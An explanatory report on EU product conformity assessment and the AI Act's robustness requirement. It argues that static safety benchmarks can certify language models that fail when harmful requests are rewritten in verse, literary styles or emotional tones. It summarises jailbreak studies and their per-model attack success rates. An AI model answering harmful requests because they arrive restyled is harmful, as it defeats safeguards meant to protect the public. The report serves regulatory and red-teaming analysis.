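# Conformity assessment for AI robustness when attacks differ from the test

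## How EU product certification works and what a robustness claim says

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a manufacturer shows, before selling a product, that it meets the legal requirements. In the European Union it applies to toys, lifts, radio equipment and medical devices, and the AI Act of 2024 extends it to high-risk AI systems, which are those with certain listed uses or in certain regulated products. Most EU product laws set broad requirements and leave the technical detail, including tests, to standards. A product that follows a standard recognised for this purpose is presumed lawful unless someone shows otherwise. How much a certificate shows about a product therefore depends largely on the tests in the standard.

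Robustness is hard to handle this way. It is, roughly, an AI system's ability to keep working properly when its inputs or surroundings change. Some language models refuse harmful requests in a public test but comply when someone makes the same requests in a different style. A standard built around the public test would pass these models.

### From a legal demand to a test

A plush bear with plastic eyes, made for one-year-olds, must comply with the European Union's *Directive 2009/48/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the Toy Safety Directive. The directive requires that a toy for children under three, its components and anything that comes off it be too large for a child to swallow or inhale. It also requires toys and their parts to withstand the stresses of use without breaking in a way that could injure someone. These broad legal demands are called essential requirements,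 and they do not specify how hard to pull on the bear's eyes when testing it.

The European Commission explains in *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022) that essential requirements set the result to attain or the hazard to deal with, but deliberately leave the technical solution open. Legislators then need not amend the law whenever materials or designs change. This also makes the requirements vague. For example, the toy directive covers use "in a foreseeable way, bearing in mind the behaviour of children", which a laboratory cannot test as it stands.

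To get something testable, the Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three European standards organisations, CEN, CENELEC and ETSI. The request sets out which legal requirements the standard should aim to cover. Committees of experts then draft the European standard, which is called a harmonised standard. It can contain technical specifications, methods of measurement and sometimes numerical limits. For the bear, a clause that a laboratory could test might say that a machine must pull each eye with a set force for a set time, and that nothing that comes loose may fit inside a gauge the size of a small child's throat.

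A harmonised standard has special legal effect only from the date the Commission cites it by publishing its reference in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette. The Commission first checks the standard against the law. It can then refuse to cite the standard, or cite it with restrictions, as it has done for radio equipment.

Developing a standard takes six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026). In October 2026 the Commission proposed changes meant to cut that to four years, which the European Parliament and the Council have yet to examine. Even four years is a long time for a list of attacks on AI systems to stay current.

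### What the presumption does and where it stops

Citation creates the presumption of conformity. If the bear follows the cited standard, authorities must presume that it meets the requirements the standard covers. The European Commission, in its published answers on AI standards, describes this as a shift in the burden of proof. Public authorities can rebut the presumption, but they have to disprove conformity to do so.

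Using the standard is voluntary, because only the essential requirements are legally binding. The bear's manufacturer may instead rely on a national or international standard, or on its own specification. It must then show in more detail in the technical file how its chosen method satisfies the law, for instance through a deeper risk assessment or a gap analysis. In practice, "voluntary" may give the wrong impression, because following a cited standard leaves the manufacturer with the least to prove.

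The presumption also covers only what the standard covers. If the bear's standard covers loose parts but not burning fur, even a perfect score on the pull test creates no presumption about fire. *Article 40* of the AI Act sets the same limit. A manufacturer that fully follows a cited standard must still assess every risk of its product and check whether the standard addresses each one. KAN's *Presumption of conformity*, a note from a German body that works on occupational safety in standards, warns users that a cited standard may not cover every necessary aspect.

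A standard usually has an annex that matches its clauses to the legal requirements, and the annex should flag any requirement the standard meets only in part. But the European Commission concedes in a footnote to the Blue Guide that the standards organisations can only declare an intention to cover a requirement, and that citation then turns the intention into a presumption of conformity. Suppose the bear's standard lists the rule on small parts in its annex, but the test machine pulls the eyes straight outward and never twists them. If the Commission's checks miss the gap, the bear is presumed to meet the whole rule, including the part on twisting, until somebody objects.

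The annex is the weak point for robustness because it shows which requirement a clause serves but gives little idea of how well. A missing subject is fairly easy to spot, but a test that addresses the right subject with too narrow a set of challenges is much harder to notice.

### Who does the checking

In many sectors, applying cited standards can also remove the need for an outside examiner. Under the European Union's toy directive, a manufacturer that has applied cited standards covering all the relevant safety requirements uses internal control, which means it assesses the bear itself, keeps the documentation, and can sell the bear without outside approval.

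Otherwise the bear goes to a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has designated to assess products under the relevant law. This happens when no suitable standard exists, when the manufacturer has not applied the standard in full, when the Commission has cited the standard with a restriction, or when the manufacturer thinks the toy needs third-party assessment. The notified body evaluates the manufacturer's hazard analysis and, if satisfied, issues a certificate that lists the tests performed. The body must review the certificate at least every five years, and sooner if, for example, the manufacturer changes the production process or the materials.

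The directive tries to keep these bodies impartial by barring their assessors from designing, making or selling the toys they assess, or advising on them. The assessors' pay may not depend on how many assessments they carry out or on the results. Whether such rules are enough is disputed. When the European Commission (2025) opened a consultation on revising the New Legislative Framework, the common template for some thirty EU product laws, it listed inadequate practices of notified bodies among the problems to fix.

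Under the two routes, the more completely a standard appears to cover the law, the fewer outsiders examine the product. This is sensible for a toy bear, since a pull test gives much the same result whoever runs it. It is less obviously sensible when the result depends on how hard the tester tries to make the product fail, because a manufacturer testing its own product has little reason to try very hard.

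Whichever route applies, the manufacturer finishes by drawing up a declaration of conformity and putting the CE marking on the bear. With the declaration it takes responsibility for compliance. Shoppers may read the marking as an official seal of approval, but the manufacturer affixes it, and in the internal-control case no authority has seen the toy. Member states must nevertheless presume that a toy with the marking complies. (The regulation that replaces the directive on 1 August 2030, a date given in Eduverse's *Toy Safety Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2025/2509)*, swaps the declaration for a digital product passport. It keeps the presumption in nearly the same words, as Eduverse's *Conformity, CE marking and the digital product passport* shows.)

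### After the product is on sale

The last step is market surveillance, in which national authorities check products already on the market. If an authority has good reason to think the bear is dangerous, it evaluates the bear against all the requirements of the directive and may look beyond what the standard covers. For example, an inspector can twist the eye. If the eye comes off, the authority requires the manufacturer to correct the fault, withdraw the bear from the supply chain or recall it from buyers. If the manufacturer does too little, the authority can restrict or ban sales.

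An authority that goes this far must tell the Commission and the other member states why the bear failed, including whether it fell short of the safety requirements or the harmonised standard had shortcomings. So EU law recognises that a product can pass its tests and still be unsafe. A member state or the European Parliament can also object to a standard directly, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw its citation.

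Correcting a standard takes time, though, and the correction mostly affects later certificates. When a revised standard replaces an old one, certificates that notified bodies issued under the old one do not automatically lapse, according to the European Commission's Blue Guide. Products may normally stay on the market until those certificates expire, although manufacturers and notified bodies have to follow changes in the state of the art and act on those that matter. This delay is tolerable for plush toys, but it is a more serious problem for AI systems because a new attack can spread in days.

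The Commission's work programme for 2026 listed reviews of the rules on standards, the common template and market surveillance. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) groups these three initiatives together as a planned "European product act".

### What a robustness claim leaves open

Anyone with the right machine can check a claim that a part withstands a pull of a given number of newtons. A claim that an AI system is robust is incomplete until it specifies which changes the system withstands, how large they may be and how the tester measured the result. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, expects standards to set the conditions and environments for measuring robustness, but says a standard may not be able to prescribe the measurement for every AI system. Under internal control, the provider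 then has to supply the missing details.

Developers commonly base a robustness claim on a benchmark, a fixed collection of test items with a rule for scoring the answers. In safety benchmarks for language models, the items are often harmful requests, and the score is the attack success rate, the share of requests that the model answers unsafely. If a model answers 10 of 1,000 such requests unsafely, its attack success rate is 1%. A different set of requests, or a different judge of what counts as unsafe, can give the same model a different rate.

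A system in use receives inputs that differ from its training or test data. This difference is called distribution shift, and it arises in two quite different ways.

Some differences between testing and use arise without an attacker. A hospital may buy a new scanner whose images differ in contrast from those the system was trained on, or a chatbot built for office workers may become popular with teenagers. Such changes can do serious damage, but nobody chose them to make the system fail.

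An attacker chooses inputs that get past the system's defences. Someone who wants a forbidden answer can try ten phrasings and use the one that the model doesn't refuse, so the shift depends on the system's own weaknesses. It can also depend on the test, because an attacker who has read the standard knows which phrasings the provider had to check. The Brussels Times reports that the October 2026 proposal would write free access to standards developed under EU law into law. That is good for the rule of law, but it also means that no one can count on test items printed in a standard staying secret.

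### Average failure and worst-case failure

A little notation makes the difference exact. Let S be a set of n inputs x₁, …, xₙ, and let f(x) be 1 if the system fails on input x and 0 if it does not. The average failure rate over S is

R(S) = [f(x₁) + f(x₂) + … + f(xₙ)] / n

When the inputs are harmful requests and a failure is an unsafe answer, R(S) is the attack success rate. Now let T be a range of possible sets: the original requests, the same requests in verse, the same requests in legal prose, and so on. The worst-case failure rate over T is the largest of the separate averages:

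W(T) = the maximum of R(S) over all sets S in T

If the tested set S is one of the sets in T, then R(S) cannot exceed W(T), so the test result is a lower bound on the worst case. It is not an upper bound, because the sum in R(S) includes only the inputs in S. Two models can therefore give identical answers to every item of a benchmark and behave in opposite ways on all other inputs.

Suppose the model with the 1% score fails on 2% of the requests in legal prose and 60% of those in verse (invented numbers). Its worst-case rate over the three sets is 60%. The average of the three rates is 21%, which isn't close to any of them and would mislead anyone whose attacker writes verse.

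Under one condition a low average does carry over. If the new circumstances make no input more than k times as common as it was in the test, the failure rate can grow at most k-fold, since each failing input then counts for at most k times its old share. With a tested rate of 1% and k = 2, the new rate is at most 2%. Plenty of natural shift is like this: a clinic sees twice as many elderly patients as the test contained, and the system does a bit worse. (A new scanner is not like this. Its images were absent from the test, so no value of k applies.)

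This condition does not hold against an attacker. Someone who finds one of the ten failing requests can keep sending it, so a system with a tested failure rate of 1% fails 100% of the time for that person. If the test included no requests written in verse, the 1% also puts no limit on how often the system will fail on them.

A worst-case figure covers only the range T that somebody chose. A figure for three styles is easy to measure but proves little about a fourth. No laboratory could measure the figure over every possible input, although that would show how robust the system is.

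The pull test works for the toy bear because engineers can measure the range of toddlers' strength, and toddlers don't deliberately search for seams the laboratory left untested. People who attack AI systems do search for untested weaknesses, which raises the question of what a test for a legal requirement like robustness must contain before a pass justifies the presumption of conformity.

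## Language models that pass a safety benchmark and fail when the style changes

Researchers have measured real models that come close to the fictional one that fails on 1% of plain requests and 60% of those in verse. In *Adversarial Humanities Benchmark*, Galisai, Cifani and colleagues (2026) tested 31 models on harmful requests from a public safety benchmark and on versions that a language model had rewritten in five literary or scholarly styles. The attack success rate was 3.84% on the original requests and ranged from 36.8% for the least effective style to 64.7% for the most effective.

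The original requests come from AILuminate, a benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025) describes them as single messages in English covering about a dozen kinds of hazard, some worded as a naive user would write them and others as a knowledgeable user would. Developers can practise on one set of requests, while MLCommons keeps a parallel set hidden for official grading so that nobody can tune a model to the exact items. But a hidden set in the same plain style would not have exposed the failures that Galisai and colleagues found.

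The benchmark has 7,047 items, and the rise is spread across categories. In each of the three risk groups it takes from the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models (weapons of mass destruction, cyber offence and harmful manipulation), the rate is between 54.7% and 57.5%. The paper gives the pooled rate as 55.14% in one place and 55.75% in another, a difference too small to matter here.

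Failure rates vary far more between models than between hazards. After the requests were rewritten, rates ranged from 9.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 81.0% for Gemini 3 Flash Preview. Anthropic's models had the lowest rate of any developer at 16.7%, up 14 points from the original requests. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 rose 72.5 points to 74.1%. Subtracting these increases gives original rates of roughly 2.7% and 1.6%, so Kimi K2.5 looked slightly safer than Anthropic's models on the original benchmark but failed more than four times as often after the style changed.

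Each of these rewrites changes the style, but also adds a literary or scholarly analysis for the model to carry out. A strictly stylistic change would leave the task the same, and the results don't separate the effect of the style from the effect of the extra task.

### The same requests in verse

An earlier study from the same research group, Icaro Lab in Italy, comes closer to isolating the effect of style. In *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025, revised January 2026), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues put 1,200 AILuminate requests to 25 models from nine developers, once in plain prose and once in verse. (A jailbreak is an input that gets past a model's safeguards.) A language model wrote the verse under instructions to keep the original intent and add nothing harmful. The researchers sent no follow-up messages and collected about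 60,000 answers.

Three other language models judged each answer safe or unsafe, and the majority verdict was used. To check these verdicts, five people gave 2,100 labels to 600 of the answers. The paper calls the agreement strong but gives no figure for it in the main text. Elsewhere, it describes the human sample as 5% of all outputs, which would be about 3,000 answers rather than 600.

Across all models, the attack success rate rose from 8.08% in prose to 43.07% in verse. The average hides an enormous spread, as this selection from the results shows:

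| Model | Plain requests | Same requests in verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat v3.1 | 8.81% | 76.71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.15% | 66.73% |
| Qwen3 Max | 2.93% | 55.44% |
| Grok 4 | 16.04% | 34.40% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.82% | 8.94% |
| GPT-5 | 1.10% | 6.14% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 2.01% | 5.45% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.27% | 0.60% |
| All 25 models | 8.08% | 43.07% |

The word "universal" in the title overstates the result. Five of the 25 models failed less than 7% of the time in verse, and one of those, Claude Haiku 4.5, failed less often in verse than in prose. The title fits the models from DeepSeek, Google and Mistral fairly well but fits those from OpenAI and Anthropic poorly.

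The plain benchmark was also more informative than the averages suggest. If a standard had set a pass mark of 3% on the plain requests, eight of the 25 models would have passed, and seven of those eight also stayed below 10% in verse. The plain scores would therefore have given a reasonable rough list of the more robust models.

The eighth model, Qwen3 Max, is the one that matters for certification, because a certificate covers one product rather than a group. Its score on 1,200 plain requests corresponds to about 35 unsafe answers, compared with about 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5, and no sensible pass mark would separate the two. When the same requests are written in verse, the counts are about 665 for Qwen3 Max and about 7 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

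### Other attacks and newer models

An MLCommons attack test gives some idea of whether verse is unusually effective. Goel and colleagues applied publicly known jailbreak techniques to AILuminate requests and tried them on 39 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The share of safe answers fell from 79.89% to 60.07%, so unsafe answers rose by 19.8 percentage points, compared with 35.0 points for verse.

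The two rises are not directly comparable, as Bisconti and colleagues partly acknowledge. The studies used different models and different judges. The MLCommons judge flagged 20% of answers to the plain requests, while the judge in the poetry study flagged 8%. More importantly, the MLCommons figure is an average over many techniques, some of which barely worked. Still, for every technique but one, at least one model lost more than 30 points. Verse is probably a strong attack but not an outlier. Goel and colleagues warn that the result depends critically on which techniques the tester includes.

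This general sensitivity to style was already known. *RefusalBench* (2026), a study of refusals in biology, cites an earlier benchmark, SORRY-Bench, in which 20 linguistic changes, including changes of dialect and formatting, substantially altered refusal rates.

Even the tone of a request can affect whether a model complies. In *Say It Differently*, Panda and Rai (2025) rewrote 512 harmful requests in eleven tones, such as fearful, polite or threatening, and tried them on 16 models, most of them small or already dated. Fear, curiosity and compassion worked better than hostility. The headline result is that success rates rose by up to 57 points, but this may overstate the effect of any single tone. On one of the three datasets, the rates by model average about 36% after the more natural kind of rewriting, while the most effective single tone reaches only 13.8%. The table by model therefore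 seems to count a request as successful if any of the eleven tones worked, which gives the attacker eleven tries, against one for the original wording.

Panda and Rai also tried a defence in which a second model restates each request neutrally before the target model reads it. For Llama 3.3 70B on the same dataset, the rate rose from 10.5% on the original requests to 63.0% after rewriting, then fell to 14.0% with the defence. This is decent evidence that tone caused much of the increase, although a neutral restatement may also soften the request itself.

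Most of the models in these studies are no longer current. Later tests find lower rates for some newer models, but the problem has not gone away:

- Franco (2026), in *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests. A single persuasive rewrite succeeded 3.00% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8, 0.42% against Fable 5 and 7.63% against its successor, Fable 5.1. A newer attacking model wrote the rewrites for Fable 5.1, so part of that last figure may reflect a better attacker. Persuasion also changes the argument around a request as well as its form.
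- Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, varied the wording, register and framing of items from 19 benchmarks and also placed the items in simulated working situations. Across 18 models, safety scores were 14 to 37 points lower when each item counted by its worst result instead of its average.
- *DeflectBench* (2026) covers milder content, namely requests for fallacious arguments about 80 claims. Among four frontier models, the framing and the type of fallacy moved refusals by nearly 100 points within a single model. No human checked the judges' labels.

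Emmerson and colleagues' scoring rule is stricter than the worst-case rate W(T) because it uses the worst version of each item separately. The score also includes the simulated situations, so the drop does not measure the effect of style alone.

Franco's results also show how a list of attacks goes out of date. Fixed disguises such as ciphers and stock role-play, which have circulated for years, succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 0.17% of attempts. The best method that rewrote the request in response to each refusal reached 8.5%. The model would have scored almost perfectly on a test made only of the old disguises.

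### Why a refusal does not carry over

A language model learns to read from an enormous body of text in many styles, but it learns to refuse requests from a much smaller set of examples. Its tendency to refuse may therefore apply mainly to requests that resemble those examples, even though it can understand a request in verse well enough to answer it. Researchers call this mismatched generalisation.

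Galisai and colleagues take that idea from 2023 work by Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, along with a second idea called competing objectives. Training rewards a model for completing tasks and following instructions as well as for refusing harmful requests. When a harmful request is part of a demanding analysis task, the training to complete the task can outweigh the training to refuse. This would explain why Galisai and colleagues' rewrites, which add such a task, succeed more often than plain verse, but no experiment in their paper tests it.

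In *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs*, Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues (2026) studied the internals of one model, Qwen3-14B, whose attack success rate rose from 10.4% in prose to 46.9% in verse. They recorded the model's attention, the weights that determine how strongly each earlier word influences the next one, and trained simple classifiers on the patterns. From attention alone, a classifier could tell verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Within either format, classifiers could predict whether the model would answer unsafely with only about 66% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing.

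So the model does detect verse, but this seems to have little connection with whether it refuses. In a smaller experiment on 30 pairs of requests, the researchers removed features of verse from poems or added them to prose. Changing one feature altered the verdict in about 16% of cases, and no single feature was necessary or sufficient. They attribute the failures to a combination of unusual form and softened vocabulary, which together make a request unlike anything the model learned to refuse.

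This result comes from one mid-sized model and covers only attention, which is part of what a network computes. The signal that determines whether the model refuses or answers may be stronger elsewhere in the network. Still, if the explanation is even roughly right, verse is one of a great many ways a prompt can differ from the training examples, and a tester who adds verse to the benchmark covers only that one.

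Some of the good scores may reflect poor comprehension rather than sound refusal. Within the GPT-5 family, the smallest model had the lowest attack success rate in verse (1.47%) and the largest had the highest (6.14%). Bisconti and colleagues suggest that small models may fail to understand the request in the poem. If so, a more capable successor could lose this protection. They present this as a guess, and Anthropic's larger models also did well.

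### How far the objections go

The judge models may have mislabelled some answers. In both Icaro Lab studies, a DeepSeek model rewrote the requests, served as one of the judges and was one of the models tested. Galisai and colleagues instructed their judges to mark doubtful answers unsafe, and their paper reports no comparison with human labels. MLCommons does report error rates for its judge. In a check that used attacked requests, it missed 17.1% of harmful answers and flagged 29.7% of harmless ones. False alarms must have been rarer on the plain requests, because the judge flagged only 20.1% of all answers there. More frequent false alarms on attacked requests make a model look less safe under attack than it is.

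Judge error probably inflates some of the rates in the poetry result, but it would be surprising if it produced most of a 35-point rise. To explain the whole rise, the judges would have had to wrongly flag about a third of all the answers to verse. The same judges flagged only 0.60% of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the same poems, so verse alone does not make them flag an answer. This evidence isn't quite decisive, because a flat refusal is easy to judge. False alarms are more likely when a model complies but produces something useless, and the study's rules count compliant engagement with a harmful request as unsafe.

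Bisconti and colleagues call their rates a likely lower bound because they labelled answers conservatively. But in the same passage they say that model judges tend to exaggerate harm. Without a figure for how often the model judges agreed with the human labels, a reader can't tell which effect is larger.

Each of the two Icaro Lab studies also used only one rewriting model, and a different model or a person might get quite different rates. The poetry study provides a partial check with 20 handwritten poems, which succeeded 62% of the time. Claude Opus 4.1 failed on 7 of these 20 poems (35%), compared with 5.45% of the automatic verse. The two rates are not directly comparable, because the handwritten sample is tiny and leans heavily towards weapons and hacking. But the handwritten results give no reason to think that the automatic verse overstated the problem. Panda and Rai also found a rise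 when they used an OpenAI model to rewrite their requests, so the direction of the effect does not depend on one rewriting model, although its size may.

Rewriting can also change what a request means. The poetry study discarded poems that had moved into another hazard category, which were fewer than 1% of the total. This is a loose check, because rewriting can change a request without changing its category. Emmerson and colleagues had a person compare a sample of their own rewritten items with the originals. The person, who did not know which method had produced each rewrite, judged the harm to be the same in 83% of cases. The share was lowest for manipulation.

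This kind of drift raises the attack success rate only if the judge makes a mistake or the new request is more harmful than the old one. If a rewrite turns a harmful request into a harmless one, a good answer is harmless too, and a competent judge should mark it safe.

The objection about filters is harder to answer. Companies often add filters, which are separate programs that check a model's inputs and outputs. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) splits the single refusal rate that a benchmark reports into blocks by the input filter, refusals by the model itself, and blocks by the output filter. On a set of harmless requests that look harmful, the provider's filter blocked 17.4% of requests to Claude Opus 5 and the model refused another 6.2%, so nearly three quarters of the refusals that appeared to come from the model came from the filter.

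The poetry study used each provider's default settings, so it may have included some filters, but it did not examine stricter settings or the extra safeguards that a business might add. A finished product could be considerably safer than its model, or no safer. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI tested four leading models together with their safeguards, using combinations of known attack techniques. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 did not. FAR.AI adds that withstanding them is "not a certificate of safety", because the test covers only the attacks that its researchers ran.

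### Whether benchmark scores overstate robustness

Bisconti and colleagues conclude that evidence from benchmarks alone may systematically overstate real-world robustness, and that conformity assessment should add tests that vary style. They assume that regulators rely on static benchmarks, but this is a question about the AI Act that their data don't address.

The paper's supporting claim that a minimal change of style can reduce refusal rates by an order of magnitude is too strong. In its own results, the share of safe answers fell from about 92% to 57%, a large drop but well short of tenfold. The share of unsafe answers rose by a factor of five on average and nearly nineteen for Qwen3 Max.

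The phrase "real world" also goes beyond what they measured. The study has no data on how often people disguise harmful requests, or on whether the unsafe answers would have helped anyone do harm. The plain score may be about right for users who write plainly. The results do support the conclusion for users who are willing to rephrase, at least with Qwen3 Max and several other models that had looked respectable.

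Adding verse to the benchmark would not have fixed it. Claude Haiku 4.5, the model that improved in verse, gave unsafe answers to 25.5% of the rewritten requests when Galisai and colleagues tested it and 30 other models a few months later. For gpt-oss-120b, the rate was 8.9% in verse and 55.6% in the later study. The judges, the rewriting model and the added analysis tasks differ between the two studies, so the gap does not isolate the effect of style. But a laboratory that had learned from the poetry paper and tested both prose and verse would have passed Claude Haiku 4.5 on both, with no indication of how it would respond to the styles in the later study.

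## What the AI Act requires on robustness, and where its standards stand

Article 15 of the AI Act is an essential requirement on robustness that applies only to high-risk AI systems. It is about as broad as the requirement on small parts in toys, and the Act contains no benchmark or pass mark. A language model on its own is not a high-risk system, so the 25 models in the poetry study come under a different chapter with different duties, unless somebody builds one of them into a high-risk product.

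Article 15 applies, for example, to a program that ranks job applications for an employer, because recruitment is on the Act's list of high-risk uses (Annex III). It applies even if the provider built the program on somebody else's general-purpose model.

The provider still has time to prepare because the Digital Omnibus on AI (Official Journal of the European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) postponed the Act's high-risk rules in July 2026, partly because the standards were not ready. The rules will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

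### What Article 15 asks for

Article 15(1) requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and consistent performance in all three throughout the system's lifecycle. Other paragraphs add some detail:

- Article 15(2) tells the Commission to encourage benchmarks and methods for measuring accuracy, robustness and other aspects of performance.
- Article 15(4) covers robustness. The system must be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in itself or its surroundings, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. Back-up systems are one way to achieve this. A system that keeps learning in use also needs protection against its own biased outputs returning as training data.
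- Article 15(5) covers cybersecurity. The system must withstand attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance by exploiting its vulnerabilities. The listed attacks include poisoned training data and inputs designed to make the model err.

The paragraph on benchmarks only requires the Commission to encourage them. A benchmark gains legal effect only if it becomes part of a cited standard or an equivalent document. A good score on AILuminate, the benchmark used in the poetry study, creates no presumption of conformity.

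The word "appropriate" does not specify a number. Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, treat it as a general principle that the later paragraphs make specific. They read the Act as requiring a system to be as resilient as possible to accidents but only resilient to attacks, which makes the law slightly stricter about accidents. They suggest the reason is that providers can mostly control errors and faults but cannot control attackers. This explanation fits a faulty sensor better than a language model, whose provider has no more control over the phrasing of innocent users than over that of malicious ones.

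Neither wording requires perfection. The provider must take account of the system's purpose and the state of the art, and the Act's rules on risk management allow some remaining risk. Because the state of the art changes, Nolte and colleagues conclude that the provider must keep reviewing what level is appropriate. Until a standard settles the matter, the provider decides which changes in an application the ranking program should withstand and how much worse the program may then perform.

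The choice of metric alone can make a system look robust. Researchers often measure robustness as the drop in accuracy between ordinary and altered inputs. Suppose the program screens letters from 1,000 applicants, of whom 50 are suitable (the numbers are invented). On ordinary letters it finds 40 of the 50 and wrongly selects 20 others, so it makes 30 mistakes and is 97% accurate. When the same people write in a chattier style, it rejects everyone, so it makes 50 mistakes and is 95% accurate. Accuracy has dropped by only two percentage points, but the share of suitable applicants the program finds has fallen from 80% to zero.

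Nolte and colleagues warn about this kind of choice, which they call "robustness hacking", and want standards or Commission guidelines to specify how providers should choose a metric. They also point out that the Act doesn't define "consistent" performance or "lifecycle".

### Whether a restyled request is an error or an attack

Suppose a hiring program ranks applicants too high when they write in legal prose. A lawyer who applies in the legal prose she always writes is not attacking the program, and its inconsistent response to her falls under Article 15(4). Another applicant hears about the flaw and rewrites his letter to exploit it. Even if his letter is identical to hers, Article 15(5) fits his case because he is a third party whom nobody authorised to influence the ranking.

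That follows from how Nolte and colleagues divide Article 15. They assign unintentional causes to robustness and deliberate ones to cybersecurity, so natural distribution shift falls mostly under 15(4) and adversarial inputs mostly under 15(5).

A chatbot user who puts a forbidden request into verse fits the wording of Article 15(5) less well, because the user has permission to send prompts and is not obviously a "third party" to the system. Read literally, the provision might not cover this case. Nolte and colleagues still place jailbreaks closer to cybersecurity than to robustness, because a jailbreak exploits a vulnerability to get past a safety constraint. Their reading seems better, since permission to use a system does not normally include permission to defeat its safeguards. The Act's recital on the cybersecurity of general-purpose models also includes the circumvention of safety measures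 among the threats.

Recital 27, by contrast, puts resistance to attempts to alter a system's use under "technical robustness". Nolte and colleagues explain this wording as carried over from the 2019 ethics guidelines on which the Act builds, since the Commission's first draft had already moved attacks to cybersecurity. Courts have not been able to settle the question because the high-risk rules do not yet apply.

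Article 15(5) also requires specific measures against "AI-specific vulnerabilities", which the Act does not define. Nolte and colleagues propose a test: a weakness is AI-specific if it would disappear when the AI model was replaced with a system of fixed rules written by people. A rule that awards points for each year of experience entered in a form would give the same score whether or not the cover letter was in legal prose, so the ranking program's weakness for style is clearly AI-specific under this test.

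How a laboratory should test depends on which paragraph applies. For innocent variation, it can collect the styles that applicants really use and measure how often the program fails on them. For deliberate rewriting, it has to search for the style that works best, since an attacker will do the same. If a standard treated style only as a robustness problem, its test might report an average failure rate when the worst case matters. Separate draft standards cover robustness and cybersecurity, so each group of drafters may also leave style to the other.

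Article 15 applies to the whole system, while the poetry study tested models with whatever filters their providers enable by default. Nolte and colleagues argue that providers should assess each component separately and then combine the results. The combined estimate of unsafe answers could be far too low if the components share a weakness. Suppose an input filter misses 10% of harmful requests and the model behind it answers 10%. If the two fail independently, 1% of requests get an unsafe answer. If the same poems get past both, the figure can be as high as 10%. Nolte and colleagues mention such interdependencies as a difficulty, and stylistic variation makes them quite likely, because a filter and a model may both have learned mainly from harmful requests in plain prose. A test of the finished system would detect the shared weakness.

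### When a notified body examines the system

The ranking program never has to go to a notified body. Article 43, as reproduced by Springlex, assigns seven of the eight groups of listed uses to internal control, including education, employment, access to credit and law enforcement. Under this procedure, the provider checks its own quality management and technical documentation.

Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, are the exception. Their provider may choose between internal control and a notified body if it has applied the harmonised standards in full, or has applied common specifications, which the Commission writes itself as a substitute. *Article 43* requires a notified body when the standard is missing, restricted or not fully applied, much the same situations as for toys. If a standard is missing but common specifications exist, the provider keeps the choice only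 by applying them. If the Commission has restricted a standard, the notified body examines only the restricted part.

The provider may pick any notified body. If police, immigration or asylum authorities or EU institutions will use the system, a market surveillance authority acts as the notified body instead.

A weak standard can therefore lead to less scrutiny than no standard, because it can remove the outside examiner. Suppose a cited standard tests the robustness of face recognition only on a fixed set of ordinary photographs. A provider that passes this test and follows the rest of the standards may choose internal control. Authorities must then presume that the system is robust enough, even though nobody outside the company has tested it with a mask. Without the standard, a notified body would have had to examine the system, and a competent one would probably have tried a mask.

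If the Commission notices the problem, it can prevent this by citing the standard with a restriction on the robustness test, which would again require a notified body to assess that part.

A weak standard doesn't remove an outside examiner for the other seven groups, since they never had one, but it still shifts the burden of proof onto the authorities.

No robustness standard has a citation yet, so if the rules applied today, every provider of a listed biometric system would need a notified body. Lawmakers postponed the rules partly to allow time for the standards to be completed. Oddly, the delay will therefore let these providers do without a notified body once the standards are in place.

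### Common specifications and cybersecurity certificates

If standards are late or inadequate, the Commission can adopt common specifications under Article 41. A system that follows them gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard.

The standards are late, but the Commission has been reluctant to use its power to adopt common specifications. In a reply dated 12 February 2026, it told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it was not planning common specifications at that stage (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). It said it would reconsider if the finished standards proved unsatisfactory. Meanwhile it might issue guidance, which would help providers but would not create a presumption of conformity.

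The Commission's main reason is that standards reflect the state of the art and a consensus among industry and other groups. This is a fair point for most technical questions, but consensus is less clearly an advantage for a test meant to make products fail, because the companies whose products would fail are among those who have to agree on it. Common specifications could be more demanding, but the Commission would need enough experts to write them and keep them current.

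The October 2026 proposal to reform standard-setting would clarify when the Commission can use common specifications, The Brussels Times reports. It would also let companies use interim outputs of the standards process to support a claim of conformity.

Article 42(2) provides another route for the cybersecurity part of Article 15. A system with a certificate or statement of conformity under the EU's Cybersecurity Act of 2019 is presumed to meet the cybersecurity requirements as far as the certificate or statement covers them. Security laboratories typically attack a product before it gets such a certificate, so certification could be more demanding than a benchmark. However, a certificate might cover only protection against break-ins to the provider's servers and theft of the model, in which case the presumption would not extend to attacks that use prompts in verse.

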